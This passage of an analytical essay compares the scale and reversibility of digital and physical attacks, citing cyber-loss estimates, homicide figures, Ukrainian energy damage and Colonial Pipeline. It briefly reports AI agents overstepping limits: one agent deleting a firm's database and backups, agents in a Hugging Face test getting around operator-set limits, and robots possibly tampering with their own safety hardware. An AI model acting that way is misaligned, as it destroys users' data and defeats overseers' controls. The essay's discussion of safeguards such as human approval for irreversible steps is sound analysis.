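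For this reason, the World Economic Forum wants mechanical overrides that work independently of the AI. The safety system at the Saudi plant followed the same principle, which is a good one because a simple switch can't be manipulated through persuasion. But attackers may target the safeguard too, as they did with Triton. Alt and colleagues add that a robot with capable hands might be able to tamper with its own safety hardware.

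### Who authorises a drone to attack?

Weapons are the only machines people build to cause injury, so who approves each use matters most here. Pilots of many drones in the war in Ukraine watch video and choose the target. Some of these drones can then fly the last stretch on their own, which helps when the enemy jams the radio link. The pilot is still a human intermediary, even if nobody can call the drone back, because the pilot approved that particular target.

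Other weapons search for a target after launch. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used the Turkish-made Kargu-2 and other weapons against retreating fighters in 2020. It described the weapons as programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator. The panel didn't establish that the Kargu-2 had chosen a human target on its own or killed anyone, though newspapers called this the first time a robot had hunted people down by itself.

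Such a weapon would still have an operator, the soldier who launches it into an area. But no one would approve the particular person it hits, so there would be no human intermediary. Older weapons also strike without anyone approving the specific target. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, circles until it detects a radar station and then dives at it, and a land mine explodes under whoever steps on it. AI adds the ability to search for people or vehicles over a wide area, with a risk of mistaking a farmer's truck for a military one.

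The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, as revised in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't require a person to approve every target.

### Do robot bodies remove the need for people?

Software damaged centrifuges at Natanz, so Alt and colleagues go too far when they write that digital AI acts on the physical world only through human hands. They also write that AI with a body acts on the world directly, and this is right about the act itself. A robot that can carry a parcel removes the need for a courier, who might have questioned the delivery.

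Robots can't yet replace people in most physical work. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use at the end of 2024. Most stand in one place and repeat a few movements, often behind a fence. Humanoid robots are far rarer. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 in 2025.

Their abilities are uneven too. Alt and colleagues report that models trained on large collections of robot data still fail at unfamiliar handling tasks, though one recent model, π0.5, performs impressively in kitchens and bedrooms it has never seen. In a 2025 test by the company Andon Labs, language models controlled a simple wheeled robot that had to fetch butter for someone in an office. The best model scored 40 per cent, compared with 95 per cent for people. Models have improved a good deal since then, but better planning doesn't make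 a robot more dexterous.

Robots also need people to keep them running. Charging is the easiest part to automate, and household vacuum cleaners have driven themselves to a charger for years, but in one of Andon Labs' runs, a robot with a low battery could not dock. Repair is much harder to automate, because someone has to find the fault, open the machine and replace a part that may be hard to reach. Spare parts come from factories, which need materials, electricity and lorries.

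As a hypothetical example, suppose 1,000 robots run 16 hours a day and each breaks down on average once every 400 hours of work. That makes 40 breakdowns a day. If each repair takes three hours, the fleet needs 15 full-time technicians. If all the technicians leave and each robot keeps breaking down at the same rate, about 300 robots still work after a month and about 90 after two.

Robots' need for human maintenance protects people only when the harm takes longer than the robots can run without it. A robot with a charged battery needs no help for the next hour, which is long enough to injure someone. The technician who repaired it last week neither approved the attack nor carried out any part of it, so the attack has no human intermediary. Someone who wanted to use robots to guard a prison or occupy a city for a year would need technicians every day, and the technicians could refuse to come.

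But fifteen technicians are easier to pay, threaten or replace than 1,000 guards. Alt and colleagues make a similar point about coups, which have so far needed the cooperation of thousands of soldiers. They also warn that switching off a fleet may require someone to visit every warehouse, hospital and home where there are robots. A company could avoid this by keeping all its robots online so it can stop them remotely, but an attacker might then be able to use the same connection.

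## How do digital and physical attacks compare in scale?

The scale of an attack depends on how many people it reaches, how badly it hurts each of them, how many attacks one attacker can run at once, and how much the losses coincide. A robber with a knife can hurt his victim severely, but he has to be there in person, so he can't rob people in two towns at once. An online fraudster usually does less harm to each victim but can target hundreds in a day.

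| | Digital attacks | Physical attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Can affect computers in most countries within days | Mostly limited to people and buildings within range |
| Severity per victim | Usually lost money, data or time, rarely death | Often injury or death |
| Attacks at once | One person can run thousands | Usually one or a few per attacker |
| Losses that strike together | Can hit everyone who uses the same software | Can hit everyone in the same place |

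Physical attacks usually hit only a few places at once, and war is the main exception. An air force can strike a hundred places in one night, but it needs thousands of people to do it. In contrast, one computer student in Manila created ILOVEYOU, an email virus that infected millions of computers in 2000.

An example illustrates the last row of the table. Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1 per cent chance per year of losing $1 million to an attack. On average, 100 firms lose a total of $100 million a year. If the attacks are unrelated, the number of victims will be between 80 and 120 in about 19 years out of 20, and an insurer can plan for that. Now suppose all the firms depend on one program, and there is a 1 per cent chance each year that someone breaks it and every firm loses $1 million. The average loss is still $100 million a year, but the firms lose $10 billion in about one year in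 100 and nothing in the others. An insurer that had saved only $100 million would go bankrupt when the attack happened.

### What have the largest digital disasters cost?

In *Why Natural Catastrophes Will Always Be Worse than Cyber Catastrophes*, Tom Johansmeyer (2024) makes the fullest attempt to add up such disasters. He found 21 "cyber catastrophes" since 1998, with total losses of $310.4 billion in 2023 prices. Natural disasters cost about $4.3 trillion between 1998 and 2021, nearly 14 times as much. Wide reach doesn't guarantee large losses. The WannaCry ransomware reached around 150 countries and cost about $4 billion, while Hurricane Ian mainly hit Florida and the Carolinas and cost about $100 billion.

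Johansmeyer counted only events that cost at least $800 million after adjustment for inflation and affected a significant number of victims. He chose this threshold over $1 billion because it added two events to a very short list. The requirement about victims excludes attacks on single firms, such as the 2017 breach of the credit reference company Equifax, which cost $1.4 billion according to The Loop's *Surprising stats*.

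That exclusion makes sense for insurers, who worry about many customers claiming at once, but it is odd if the aim is to measure how many people or organisations an attack affects. The Equifax intruders took the personal data of about 147 million people. Johansmeyer (2026), in *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost?*, also treats the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover as a single loss. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that grades such incidents, estimated that the attack cost the country £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations, many of them suppliers. Still, adding these two cases would barely change a total of over $300 billion.

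The quality of the early estimates matters more. *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) extends the list to 24 events and acknowledges that many figures come from popular articles and company blogs that give no method. For the Chernobyl virus of 1998, Johansmeyer's only source gave a range from $250 million to "several billion". He settled on $1 billion and called the choice "loosely ring-fenced guesswork".

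About 82 per cent of the losses date from 1998 to 2004, when the sources are weakest. Three viruses, SoBig, MyDoom and Klez, account for about $185 billion of the roughly $356 billion total, in 2025 prices. The estimates for each virus fell into a higher and a lower group. Johansmeyer chose from the higher group, partly because it agreed with Mi2g, a security firm that critics accused of spreading fear. For Klez, the lower estimates were about half as high. He points out that if the early figures are exaggerated, digital disasters have cost even less than he says, which supports his conclusion but doesn't make the total more reliable.

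The comparison with natural disasters has a different problem, which is that storms are not attacks, and nobody chooses their targets or number. Storms are a good measure of whether an economy can absorb a loss, which is what Johansmeyer mainly wants to know, but they reveal little about what an attacker can achieve by force. His own list also includes one event that was not an attack, the CrowdStrike failure of 2024, which he notes in *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend* was a system error.

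War is a better comparison. Johansmeyer (2023), in *How Reversibility Differentiates Cyber from Kinetic Warfare*, cites an estimate of more than $127 billion for physical damage in Ukraine in 2022 and calls this three times the cost of the largest cyber attack, MyDoom. But MyDoom's $38 billion is in 2004 prices. At the 3 per cent inflation rate he uses elsewhere, that is about $65 billion in 2022 prices, so the war damage was only about twice as high. Russia also needed well over 100,000 soldiers, whereas MyDoom, whose author is still unknown, needed a program and many people who opened an email attachment. However, the damage figures don't count the people killed in the war, and MyDoom is not known to have killed anyone.

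### Could one digital attack cost $3.5 trillion?

Lloyd's, the London insurance market, and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies modelled an attack on a major payments system that disrupts business worldwide (Lloyd's, 2023). Across three versions of the scenario, the average loss was $3.5 trillion over five years, ranging from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion. Johansmeyer replies that this "strains credulity" because a single event would have to cost more than ten times as much as all the cyber catastrophes of the previous 25 years, and over 80 per cent as much as the natural disasters he counted.

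Lloyd's and Johansmeyer measured partly different things, since Lloyd's modelled a rare event and Johansmeyer added up past losses. Johansmeyer's total averages $12.4 billion a year. Lloyd's multiplied each possible loss by its probability and got an expected loss of $140 billion. If that covers five years, it averages $28 billion a year, which is a little over twice Johansmeyer's figure and a much smaller gap than the headline numbers suggest.

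Lloyd's describes its probabilities in two inconsistent ways. It gives the mildest version a 3.32 per cent chance of happening in the next five years, but also calls it a 1-in-30-year event, which would have about a 16 per cent chance of happening within five years. If 3.32 per cent is the yearly chance, the expected loss is $140 billion a year, or 11 times Johansmeyer's average.

The absence of such a disaster so far is compatible even with that higher risk. An event with a 1-in-30 chance of happening each year has about a 43 per cent chance of not happening in 25 years. Johansmeyer's history is therefore good evidence that such disasters are not common, but only weak evidence against a rare one.

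Lloyd's itself gives better reasons to doubt the $3.5 trillion estimate. Its *Counting the economic cost* calls the scenario "an extreme outcome" and notes that most payment companies run their own software and may share few components, so an attack would have to be extremely sophisticated to spread through all of them. There are also few precedents for calibrating the model. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks* warns that such estimates can vary tenfold depending on the assumptions. The figure is best read as a test of what insurers could survive.

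Lloyd's and Cambridge have also modelled a war that damages infrastructure and blocks major trade routes. Lloyd's (2024) puts the average loss at $14.5 trillion over five years, about four times the loss from the payments attack, with a range of $7.8 trillion to $50 trillion. War is a closer comparison to the payments attack than storms are, because the same modellers used the same measure and people cause both events. However, much of the loss comes from sanctions and rerouted ships, so the total includes more than the damage done by force.

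### Many small losses

Johansmeyer's $12.4 billion is a yearly average for the whole world, yet it is lower than the $20.9 billion in losses that people reported to the FBI's IC3 in 2025 alone. According to Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026), fraud accounted for almost 85 per cent of those American losses. A list of catastrophes leaves out these fraud losses because they are spread across hundreds of thousands of separate cases, none of them close to $800 million.

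Much of the financial damage from digital attacks therefore comes from attackers who can run many small attacks, none disastrous enough to attract attention. A society could avoid every event on Johansmeyer's list and still lose more each year to fraud than those events have cost on average.

### How many people does physical violence kill?

The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) estimated that there were 458,000 homicides in 2021. The homicide rate fell from 5.9 per 100,000 people in 2015 to 5.1 in 2024, according to UN figures quoted by Human Progress. With a world population of about 8.2 billion, the 2024 rate is equivalent to roughly 420,000 deaths.

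Armed conflict killed about 244,600 people in 2025, up from 187,000 the year before, according to OPB's *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (2026). The figures come from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a Swedish research project. About 76,500 of them died in one-sided violence, mainly deliberate attacks on civilians (Gunnarsson, *UCDP*, 2026). Another 14,500 died in fighting between groups such as drug cartels.

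Terrorism kills far fewer people than its news coverage might suggest. The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global terrorism falls to a decade low but Western fatalities surge* (2026) counts 5,582 deaths, 57 of them in the West, from 2,944 incidents in 2025.

These categories overlap. A cartel killing may appear as both a homicide and a conflict death, and many terrorist attacks take place in wars. The combined total is between about 570,000 and 670,000 deaths a year, depending on how much of the one-sided and cartel violence is also in the homicide figures.

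Nobody has a comparable count of deaths from digital attacks, but very few are known. The hospital study described earlier implies about 70 deaths among American Medicare patients over six years, or about 12 a year. If the true worldwide number were a hundred times higher, it would still be less than 0.3 per cent of homicides. This leaves out suicides after a fraud or after someone spread a sexual image of the victim. Those deaths belong in the comparison, but it would take a very large number of them to make the totals similar.

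The risk of violence also depends heavily on where someone lives. Latin America and the Caribbean had 19.3 homicides per 100,000 people in 2024, compared with 0.9 in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia, according to the United Nations' *Peace, justice and strong institutions*. Distance protects people much less from digital attacks, because fraudulent emails reach even towns that have had no murders for a decade.

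### What would the money be worth in lives?

Governments often compare money with lives, for example when they decide whether a safer road junction is worth its cost. They use the value of a statistical life, which the US Department of Transportation set at $13.2 million for 2023. This value is based on how much people will pay to reduce a small risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $132 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $13.2 million to prevent one death on average.

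Dividing a financial loss by $13.2 million converts it into lives:

| Loss | Amount | Equivalent in statistical lives |
|---|---|---|
| Average year of cyber catastrophes | $12.4 billion | 940 |
| US internet crime reported in 2025 | $20.9 billion | 1,580 |
| Lloyd's average payments scenario | $3.5 trillion | 265,000 |

At the same value per statistical life, a year's 420,000 homicides amount to about $5.5 trillion, more than 400 times the losses from cyber catastrophes in an average year. Only the Lloyd's scenario comes close to the toll of physical violence. Its losses are equivalent to 265,000 statistical lives, slightly more than the number of people who died in armed conflict in 2025.

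The conversion from dollars to lives depends heavily on the value assigned to a life. Britain's official figure is nearer $3 million, which would make $12.4 billion equivalent to about 4,100 lives. Even at that figure, the homicides would outweigh the catastrophes by about 100 to 1.

The conversion also treats very different events as equal. If 660,000 people each lose $20 to a fraud, the total is $13.2 million, but hardly anyone would consider this as bad as killing one of them. The official value is based on what people pay to reduce small risks and was never meant as the price at which someone would agree to die. The conversion also works poorly for people who lose everything. A pensioner who loses $50,000 may be harmed far more than a bank that loses $5 million, yet the bank's loss counts a hundred times as much.

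A fraudster who steals $1,000 has the money afterwards, whereas a house destroyed by a missile is lost to everyone. Economists would therefore count much of the money lost to fraud as a transfer rather than a cost to society. Subtracting all of it from the cost of fraud would be a mistake, though, because the money also pays for more fraud, including the compounds that hold trafficked workers. None of these sums includes victims' distress or loss of privacy.

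### Do digital attacks frighten people as much as physical ones?

Attacks can also distress people who only hear about them. Gross, Canetti and Vashdi (2017), in *Cyberterrorism*, showed Israeli participants mock news reports of cyber and conventional terrorist attacks and measured their anxiety. Reports of cyber attacks raised anxiety even when nobody in the story died, though reports of deadly conventional attacks had the strongest effect. The participants also became more willing to accept government surveillance of the internet.

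Deaths made a bigger difference to how people wanted to respond to an attack. In *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2022) showed 2,028 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel fabricated television reports of attacks on critical infrastructure. Only the deadly cyber attacks produced strong support for military retaliation. Anger explained this effect better than anxiety did.

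These experiments suggest that people respond more to what an attack does than to whether it is digital or physical, at least when they decide whether to retaliate. They don't show that a victim of fraud suffers as much as a victim of a stabbing. Each participant watched a report about terrorism against strangers and answered questions soon afterwards. Most digital attacks are ordinary crimes that never make the news, so they frighten few people beyond the victims and their families.

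### Does AI change the comparison?

Most physical attacks still need people or expensive machines, so AI is likely to change digital attacks more, at least for now. The usual argument is that the need for skilled labour used to limit attackers, and that AI removes this limit.

The history of viruses complicates this argument. The costliest programs on Johansmeyer's list spread by themselves and needed hardly any labour once released. Governments, which can afford large teams of specialists, account for only a small part of the total. Johansmeyer's *State-Actor Cyber Catastrophes* puts their share at $40 billion over 26 years. Losses fell sharply after 2008, probably because email filters and automatic updates improved. Defenders have therefore coped before with automated attacks that need little labour.

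But a virus repeats the same few tricks on every computer, so one update can stop most copies. An AI agent that is blocked can look for another way in. Without agents, the break-in at the software provider described earlier would probably have needed several skilled people. The Hugging Face test, with its 1,200 agents, also shows that one organisation can start many attackers at once, even by accident.

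AI could cause a terrible increase in fraud, but the remaining human work would still limit it. If AI took over the early stages that occupied 87 per cent of the staff in the Myanmar scam division, and all the workers moved to the later stages, they could handle about eight times as many victims (1 divided by 0.13).

Cheaper labour could also change who becomes a victim. Suppose each attempt at romance fraud costs $500 in wages and one in ten succeeds. The fraud pays only if each success brings in more than $5,000, so the fraudster ignores people with less. If AI reduces the cost to $5 per attempt, anyone with more than $50 becomes a profitable target. The average loss per victim might then fall even as total losses rise, and many of the new victims would be people who can least afford to lose money.

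AI may also cause more losses to happen at the same time, because a trick that works on one company's agent could work on every agent built on the same model. Similarly, defenders who rely on the same model to detect attacks would all miss the attacks it misses.

Defenders benefit from AI too, as Hugging Face did when it detected the July intrusion. In August 2025, the American defence research agency DARPA held the final of a contest for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. The systems found 54 flaws planted by the organisers and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. Defenders have some advantages in this work because they can examine and test their own code before anyone else sees it.

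A fix for a software flaw protects a computer only once it is installed. The WannaCry ransomware disrupted hospitals that had not installed a fix Microsoft had released two months before the attack. AI can write a fix in minutes, but a hospital may have to wait weeks before it can take a scanner out of service to install it. Meanwhile, an attacker can use AI to exploit the flaw, since the published fix reveals where it is.

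Large technology companies may gain as much from AI as their attackers do, because they can afford the best models and can update their own systems quickly. A dental practice or a village school probably gains less. An elderly man talking to a fraudster gains almost nothing from better software fixes and needs his bank to delay the payment instead.

Loss figures do not yet show that attackers have gained an advantage in causing disasters. In *Putting the Cyber Threat in Perspective*, Johansmeyer (2025) estimates that four digital events in 2023 and 2024 cost $8–10 billion together, compared with $318 billion for natural disasters in 2024 alone. None of the events on his later list were in 2025. But those years preceded the agents of 2026, whose ability at hacking tasks AISI estimates was doubling in less than five months. The record is therefore a reasonable guide to what attackers could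 do with people and simple viruses, but a much poorer guide to what they can do now.

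## Which harms can be undone?

The cost of an attack depends on how long its effects last as well as on how many people it reaches. A simple account adds up the damage that nobody ever restores, the cost of repairing the rest, and the loss on each day until the repair is finished:

Total loss = P + R + (L × T)

P is the permanent damage, R is the cost of repair, L is the loss per day, and T is the number of days from the attack to the repair. If the daily loss changes, perhaps because the victim finds a way to keep working, the sum of each day's losses replaces L × T.

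A hypothetical furniture maker loses $20,000 for every day it can't work. Criminals encrypt its order database, so nobody can read the data without a key. The firm has a backup from the night before, so it permanently loses only one day's orders, worth $10,000. Specialists restore the database in five days for $40,000. If the firm's workshop burned down instead, it would lose the unique patterns inside, worth $100,000, and rebuilding would cost $1 million and take 200 days.

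| | P | R | L × T | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted database, good backup | $10,000 | $40,000 | $100,000 | $150,000 |
| Encrypted database, no backup | $200,000 | $300,000 | $1,200,000 | $1,700,000 |
| Burnt workshop, no other premises | $100,000 | $1,000,000 | $4,000,000 | $5,100,000 |
| Burnt workshop, rented premises after 30 days | $100,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,110,000 | $2,210,000 |

If the firm has a good backup but nowhere else to work, the fire costs 34 times as much as the encryption. If it has no backup, and staff need 60 days to piece the orders together from paper and emails, the encryption costs $1.7 million. The fire costs only 1.3 times that amount if the firm can rent another workshop a month after the fire for an extra $3,000 a day.

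Waiting is the largest item in every row, and it can be the largest in real cases too. According to Ukrinform's *Ukrainian wind farms suffer losses worth over EUR 550M*, damage and theft during the Russian invasion cost Ukraine's wind farms more than €50 million, while forced downtime cost them over €500 million.

### Writing the correct data back

Digital damage is often easy to repair because a copy of a file is as good as the original. Rowe (2010), in *Towards Reversible Cyberattacks*, considered whether this could make warfare less destructive. He argued that people can repair damaged data and programs by overwriting them with correct data, but can't repair physical hardware this way.

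Rowe also wrote that someone has to find the damage before it can be undone. This is hard because computer systems are complex, attackers choose unusual targets within them, and many operators don't understand their systems in detail. For example, if an intruder changed the blood group in 10 of a hospital's 100,000 patient records, and the hospital had no clean copy to compare them with, its staff would have to check every record. At three minutes each, that would take 5,000 hours, or about three years of one person's work.

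Restoring from backups takes time and trained staff. People without training may load the wrong copies, leaving programs that don't work together. Some services can't wait for a repair. If the computer controlling a patient's respirator responds too late, the patient can die. Rowe adds that victims may distrust their computers long after the attack.

Rowe's main example is the wave of attacks on Georgian websites in August 2008, which coincided with a Russian invasion. The sites were fairly easy to repair once the attacks stopped. During the attacks, however, the government could not use them to tell citizens what to do, and Rowe counts some of those lost opportunities as permanent damage.

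### A pipeline and a wind farm

Johansmeyer's *What everyone misses when it comes to cyber attacks* treats reversibility as the main difference between digital and physical attacks. It describes a scale of permanence with nuclear attacks at one end, digital attacks at the other and conventional force in between.

Johansmeyer's main evidence is a pair of attacks on energy companies. In May 2021, a criminal group called DarkSide hacked Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the American East Coast. Drivers rushed to fill their tanks, but the pipeline was working again within five days. In March 2022, a missile hit the Syvash wind farm in southern Ukraine, and the farm was still out of service nine months later. He estimates the insured loss at about $10 million for the pipeline and $200 million for the wind farm.

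The comparison is weaker than it looks because neither outage measures what the weapon itself did. The ransomware encrypted Colonial's office systems, and the company then chose to stop the pipeline. In *Testimony of Joseph Blount*, Blount (2021), the chief executive, says that an employee found the ransom note just before five in the morning, a supervisor ordered a halt, and staff shut down all 5,500 miles of pipeline in about 15 minutes to keep the malware from spreading to the controls. According to Stars and Stripes (2021), Blount said that even a "one percent chance" of criminals getting into those controls was enough reason to stop.

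The five days therefore mostly measure how long Colonial took to make sure it could restart safely, not how long it took to recover fully. Fortune's *Colonial Pipeline CEO defends paying ransom* (2021) reports that the company paid about $4.4 million for a decryption tool, which helped only "to some degree", and was still restoring systems a month later. Johansmeyer acknowledges that recovery is easier when the attacker wants money, but says that victims of WannaCry and of NotPetya, a destructive program that spread in 2017, could mostly operate again within weeks without the attackers' help.

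At Syvash, the missile explains little of the nine-month outage. In *The Russians want to connect wind farms to Crimea*, Yatseno quotes Andrii Konechenkov, head of Ukraine's wind energy association, as saying the farm's operator had lost one turbine. Global Energy Monitor's *Sivashskaya wind farm* lists the site's capacity as 246 megawatts, so it must have dozens of turbines. There may have been more damage later, since Johansmeyer cites a report from September 2022. But Russian forces occupied the area, and Ukrainian repair crews could not get in. Konechenkov also said specialists in the region were staying away from work so that Russia could not connect undamaged wind farms to Crimea. Some of the region's wind capacity was therefore idle by choice, as capacity was at Colonial.

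The same pattern holds nationwide. Interfax-Ukraine's *1.3 GW of wind farms occupied by Russia* (2025) reports that Russia held 1,300 of Ukraine's 1,947 megawatts of wind capacity, and that attacks had destroyed or damaged another 40.

Owners can often repair physical damage once they regain access. The Tryfonivska solar plant, in the same region as Syvash, stopped when Russian troops arrived in March 2022. After they withdrew in November, its owner, DTEK, needed only permission to enter to start repairs, according to PV Tech's *DTEK poised to restart newly liberated Ukrainian PV plant despite damage* (2022). Shelling had damaged about a fifth of the panels, S&P Global (2023) reports, but the plant was supplying power again by the end of January. It produced only 1.5 of its usual 10 megawatts, and DTEK also had to help repair a ruined substation nearby to reach full power. A damaged Ukrainian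 wind farm received three new turbine blades for €3.23 million, according to EEAS's *EU and Denmark helped restore Ukrainian wind power plant*.

Johansmeyer is still right about war in general. An army can keep repair crews away for years and can hit the same target again after they have fixed it. *Due to Russian shelling, Zaporizhzhia NPP once again under threat*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Energy, describes how Ukrainian workers restored the main power line to the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant on 23 October after a month-long blackout, and shelling then damaged it again. A company that suffers repeated digital attacks can at least disconnect some of its computers while it repairs them.

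### Comparing blackouts

Johansmeyer's second comparison doesn't involve an occupied site. In 2015, a digital attack on Ukraine's power grid left 230,000 people without electricity for up to six hours. In 2021, Hurricane Ida left 1.1 million people in Louisiana without it for more than a week. Multiplying people by hours gives:

- Ukraine: 230,000 × 6 = at most 1.38 million person-hours.
- Louisiana: 1.1 million × 168 = at least 184.8 million person-hours.

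On these figures, the storm caused at least 130 times as many person-hours without power as the outage in Ukraine. Johansmeyer attributes the difference to the amount of physical repair needed. The storm wrecked 5,261 transformers, over 22,000 poles and 26,000 stretches of cable, and crews had to go to each site. In Ukraine, engineers restored power mainly by closing switches by hand.

The ratio is less exact than it seems. *Lights Out* (Johansmeyer, 2025) refers to over one million households, not people, and says that nearly half were still without power a week later. If the other half regained power at a steady rate during that week, the ratio would be about 100 for 1.1 million people, or about 250 for 1.1 million households averaging 2.5 people. The storm's blackout was far larger on any of these readings.

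A fairer test would compare attacks by the same attacker on the same grid, and *Lights Out* describes such a case. In April 2022, a Russian digital attack that could have cut power to 2 million Ukrainians failed. That November, Russian strikes left 4.5 million without power. Three years later, Ukrainians were going without electricity for up to 20 hours a day, according to OSW's *A devastating blow to Kyiv's energy infrastructure* (2025).

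Even this physical damage was partly reversible. Russia's 2025–2026 campaign damaged or destroyed all 15 of Ukraine's thermal power plants, yet the country resumed electricity exports in March 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Europe’s newest wind giant takes shape in Poltava*. Digital damage is not always easy to reverse either. The failed attack of April 2022 included malware designed to make it harder to restore service. The attack might have caused a much longer outage than the one in 2015, though Johansmeyer doubts that the outage would have lasted a week.

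In *Lights Out*, Johansmeyer also says he thinks a blackout caused by a digital attack would be very unlikely to lead to riots. A 2003 blackout affected 50 million people in the United States and Canada and lasted at least 29 hours without causing unrest. There was no unrest after Ida either, despite extreme heat and shortages of food and water. New York had riots during a 25-hour blackout in 1977 but not during a similar one in 1965, and he attributes the difference mainly to existing grievances. He has to rely on blackouts with other causes because no digital attack has yet caused a very large one.

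These blackouts also show that a short or repairable failure can cause lasting harm. Up to 80 per cent of the economic damage in New York in 1977 came from the unrest, and restoring power did not repair the shops that rioters had burnt down. More than 80 people died because of Ida, some from heat exhaustion.

### When digital harm is permanent

Rowe's method requires damaged data and a correct version to replace them with. When someone publishes a secret, the owner's data are intact, so there is nothing to restore. Easy copying helps a firm restore its database, but it also lets strangers keep the secret. If 1,000 people download a file and the owner persuades 990 of them to delete it, any of the other ten can publish it again.

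Some secrets matter less as time passes. A school can write a new exam if someone leaks the questions, and a company's product plans lose most of their value to competitors once the product is on sale. But a woman who is hiding from a violent husband may have to move if her address gets out, and a leaked psychiatric diagnosis can still embarrass someone thirty years later. A leaked sexual image can also cause lasting harm, because people who saw it may remember it after a website takes it down.

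Money is easier to replace, since any dollar is as good as another. When a thief has already spent a pensioner's savings, a bank can still repay her. But a repayment can come too late. If a thief steals a couple's house deposit and the seller finds another buyer, the couple may get their money back six months later but still lose the house.

Lost trust can't be restored from a backup either. After a leak, a clinic may recover every record but find that some patients no longer tell their doctors about drinking or depression. Better security may prevent another leak, but the clinic can't make those patients confide in it again. When an interrupted service leads to a death, as has probably happened in ransomware attacks on hospitals, restoring the service helps only later patients.

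### What can victims get back?

Harms can be ranked by the best outcome still open to the victim. Some losses can be restored, which means the victim gets back the same thing or one that is just as good. Others can only be compensated, which means the thing is gone but money can leave the victim roughly as well off as before. For the worst harms, a court may award money, but no realistic sum would make up for the loss.

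| Best outcome | Harm through software | Harm by force |
|---|---|---|
| Restored | Encrypted files with a good backup; a recovered account; money that a bank freezes in time | A broken window; a cut power line; a damaged solar panel |
| Only compensated | Savings that a thief has spent; sales lost during an outage | A factory's lost production after a fire; a crop that soldiers burnt |
| Neither | A published diagnosis or sexual image; a death after delayed treatment | A killing; a lost limb; a burnt medieval manuscript |

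Death is the least reversible harm, since the victim can't benefit from anything that happens later. Someone whose intimate pictures have spread may suffer for years but can still recover a good life. How far a damaged reputation can be repaired depends on what was lost. A correction may win back some customers, and compensation may cover a business's lost contracts, but neither can replace a friendship that ended over a false accusation.

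Every row of the table includes both digital and physical attacks, so knowing that an attack was digital isn't enough to tell how much of the harm will last. A more useful guide is whether the victim has a substitute for what was lost, such as a backup, a spare solar panel or another dollar. Victims of attacks on computer systems or ordinary property often do. Theft of private information is harder to undo, and violence against people is the hardest, although many injuries heal.

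Some harms also stay unrepaired even though people know how to repair them. Johansmeyer mentions war ruins still standing in Sarajevo and Mostar after three decades. Builders could replace them, but somebody has to pay, and a city with thousands of damaged buildings can't repair them all at once.

### Why does late discovery make harm harder to reverse?

Intruders first logged in to Colonial Pipeline's network on 29 April 2021, eight days before the company found the ransom note, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Ransomware victims eventually learn of the attack because the criminals have to ask for money, but an intruder who quietly copies or changes records has no reason to reveal it.

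Suppose a firm keeps each daily backup for 30 days. An intruder starts altering its stock records, and nobody notices for 45 days, by which time every backup contains altered records. If the firm had noticed after 10 days, it would still have had a clean copy, but restoring it would have erased ten days of genuine orders, which staff would have had to enter again. Keeping one backup from each month for a year protects better against late discovery, though the firm may lose more of its recent work when it uses one.

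People also act on wrong information until someone discovers the error. A doctor who relies on an altered blood test may already have given the wrong drug by then. Late discovery also gives a thief time to move stolen money out of a bank's reach, and lets people keep copying a leaked file. In the formula, this delay increases both T, because the days count from the attack, and P, because some damage becomes permanent in the meantime. Physical destruction is usually much easier to notice, as with the furniture maker, who knows about the fire the same night.

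### How can people keep harm reversible?

A backup helps only if it survives the attack and works when needed. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database also deleted its backups. Colonial didn't know for days whether it could use its backups, according to SC Media's *I did not like handing that money over to criminals*. The same article reports that, among one law firm's clients who restored their systems from backups after ransomware attacks in 2020, 20 per cent also paid the ransom. Some may have paid because restoring everything was slow, and others because criminals threatened to publish stolen data, which a backup can't prevent.

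Companies also need people who can work without the computers. Colonial ran some of its lines by hand within hours, but many of the older workers who knew how were retiring, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Senators query Colonial Pipeline CEO about cyberattack shutdown*.

A payment delay gives a customer or bank time to cancel a transfer before the money becomes hard to recover. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a suspicious payment for up to three extra days. The delay helps only if someone learns something during it. A woman who has trusted a fraudster for three months will probably still trust him when the hold ends unless her bank or a relative talks to her.

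Delaying every payment could do more harm than good. Say a bank's customers make a million payments a year to people they have never paid before, and 1,000 of these are frauds averaging $5,000. If a one-day delay stops 40% of the frauds, it saves $2 million. But if each honest payment delayed costs the customer $3 in inconvenience, the total is about $3 million. The bank would do better to delay only the 20,000 most suspicious payments. If these include half the frauds, and the delay again stops 40% of them, it saves $1 million and costs honest customers less than $60,000.

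The most promising safeguard for AI agents is to require a person's approval before any irreversible step. An agent could freely move files to a recycle bin or draft an email, but would need permission to empty the bin or send the email. The person would have fewer requests to review than if every step needed approval, so they would be more likely to read each one properly.

However, someone has to know in advance which steps are irreversible. Andrew's agent couldn't put a stranger back on a gym's waiting list after removing them, though that step may look reversible. Sharing a folder can also be irreversible, because someone may have copied the contents before the owner stops sharing it, even if that's only a minute later. A criminal running an agent also won't ask it to wait for approval, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face got around limits their operator had set.

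The organisations that agents deal with therefore need their own protection. A database that keeps deleted records for 30 days protects its owner from a careless agent, an angry employee and many intruders, as long as none of them can shorten that period. Keeping deleted records doesn't help when the harm comes from someone reading them.

Emergency stops, unlike irreversible steps, generally shouldn't require approval, because waiting for it can make the damage worse. Every employee at Colonial had the authority to stop work if they thought the system's safety was at risk, so the supervisor didn't have to wake the chief executive before shutting down the pipeline. The shutdown caused fuel shortages, but the company could restart the pipeline. A hospital can't give everyone the same authority, because switching off a respirator may kill the patient.

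## Could AI systems cause mass deaths without people's help?

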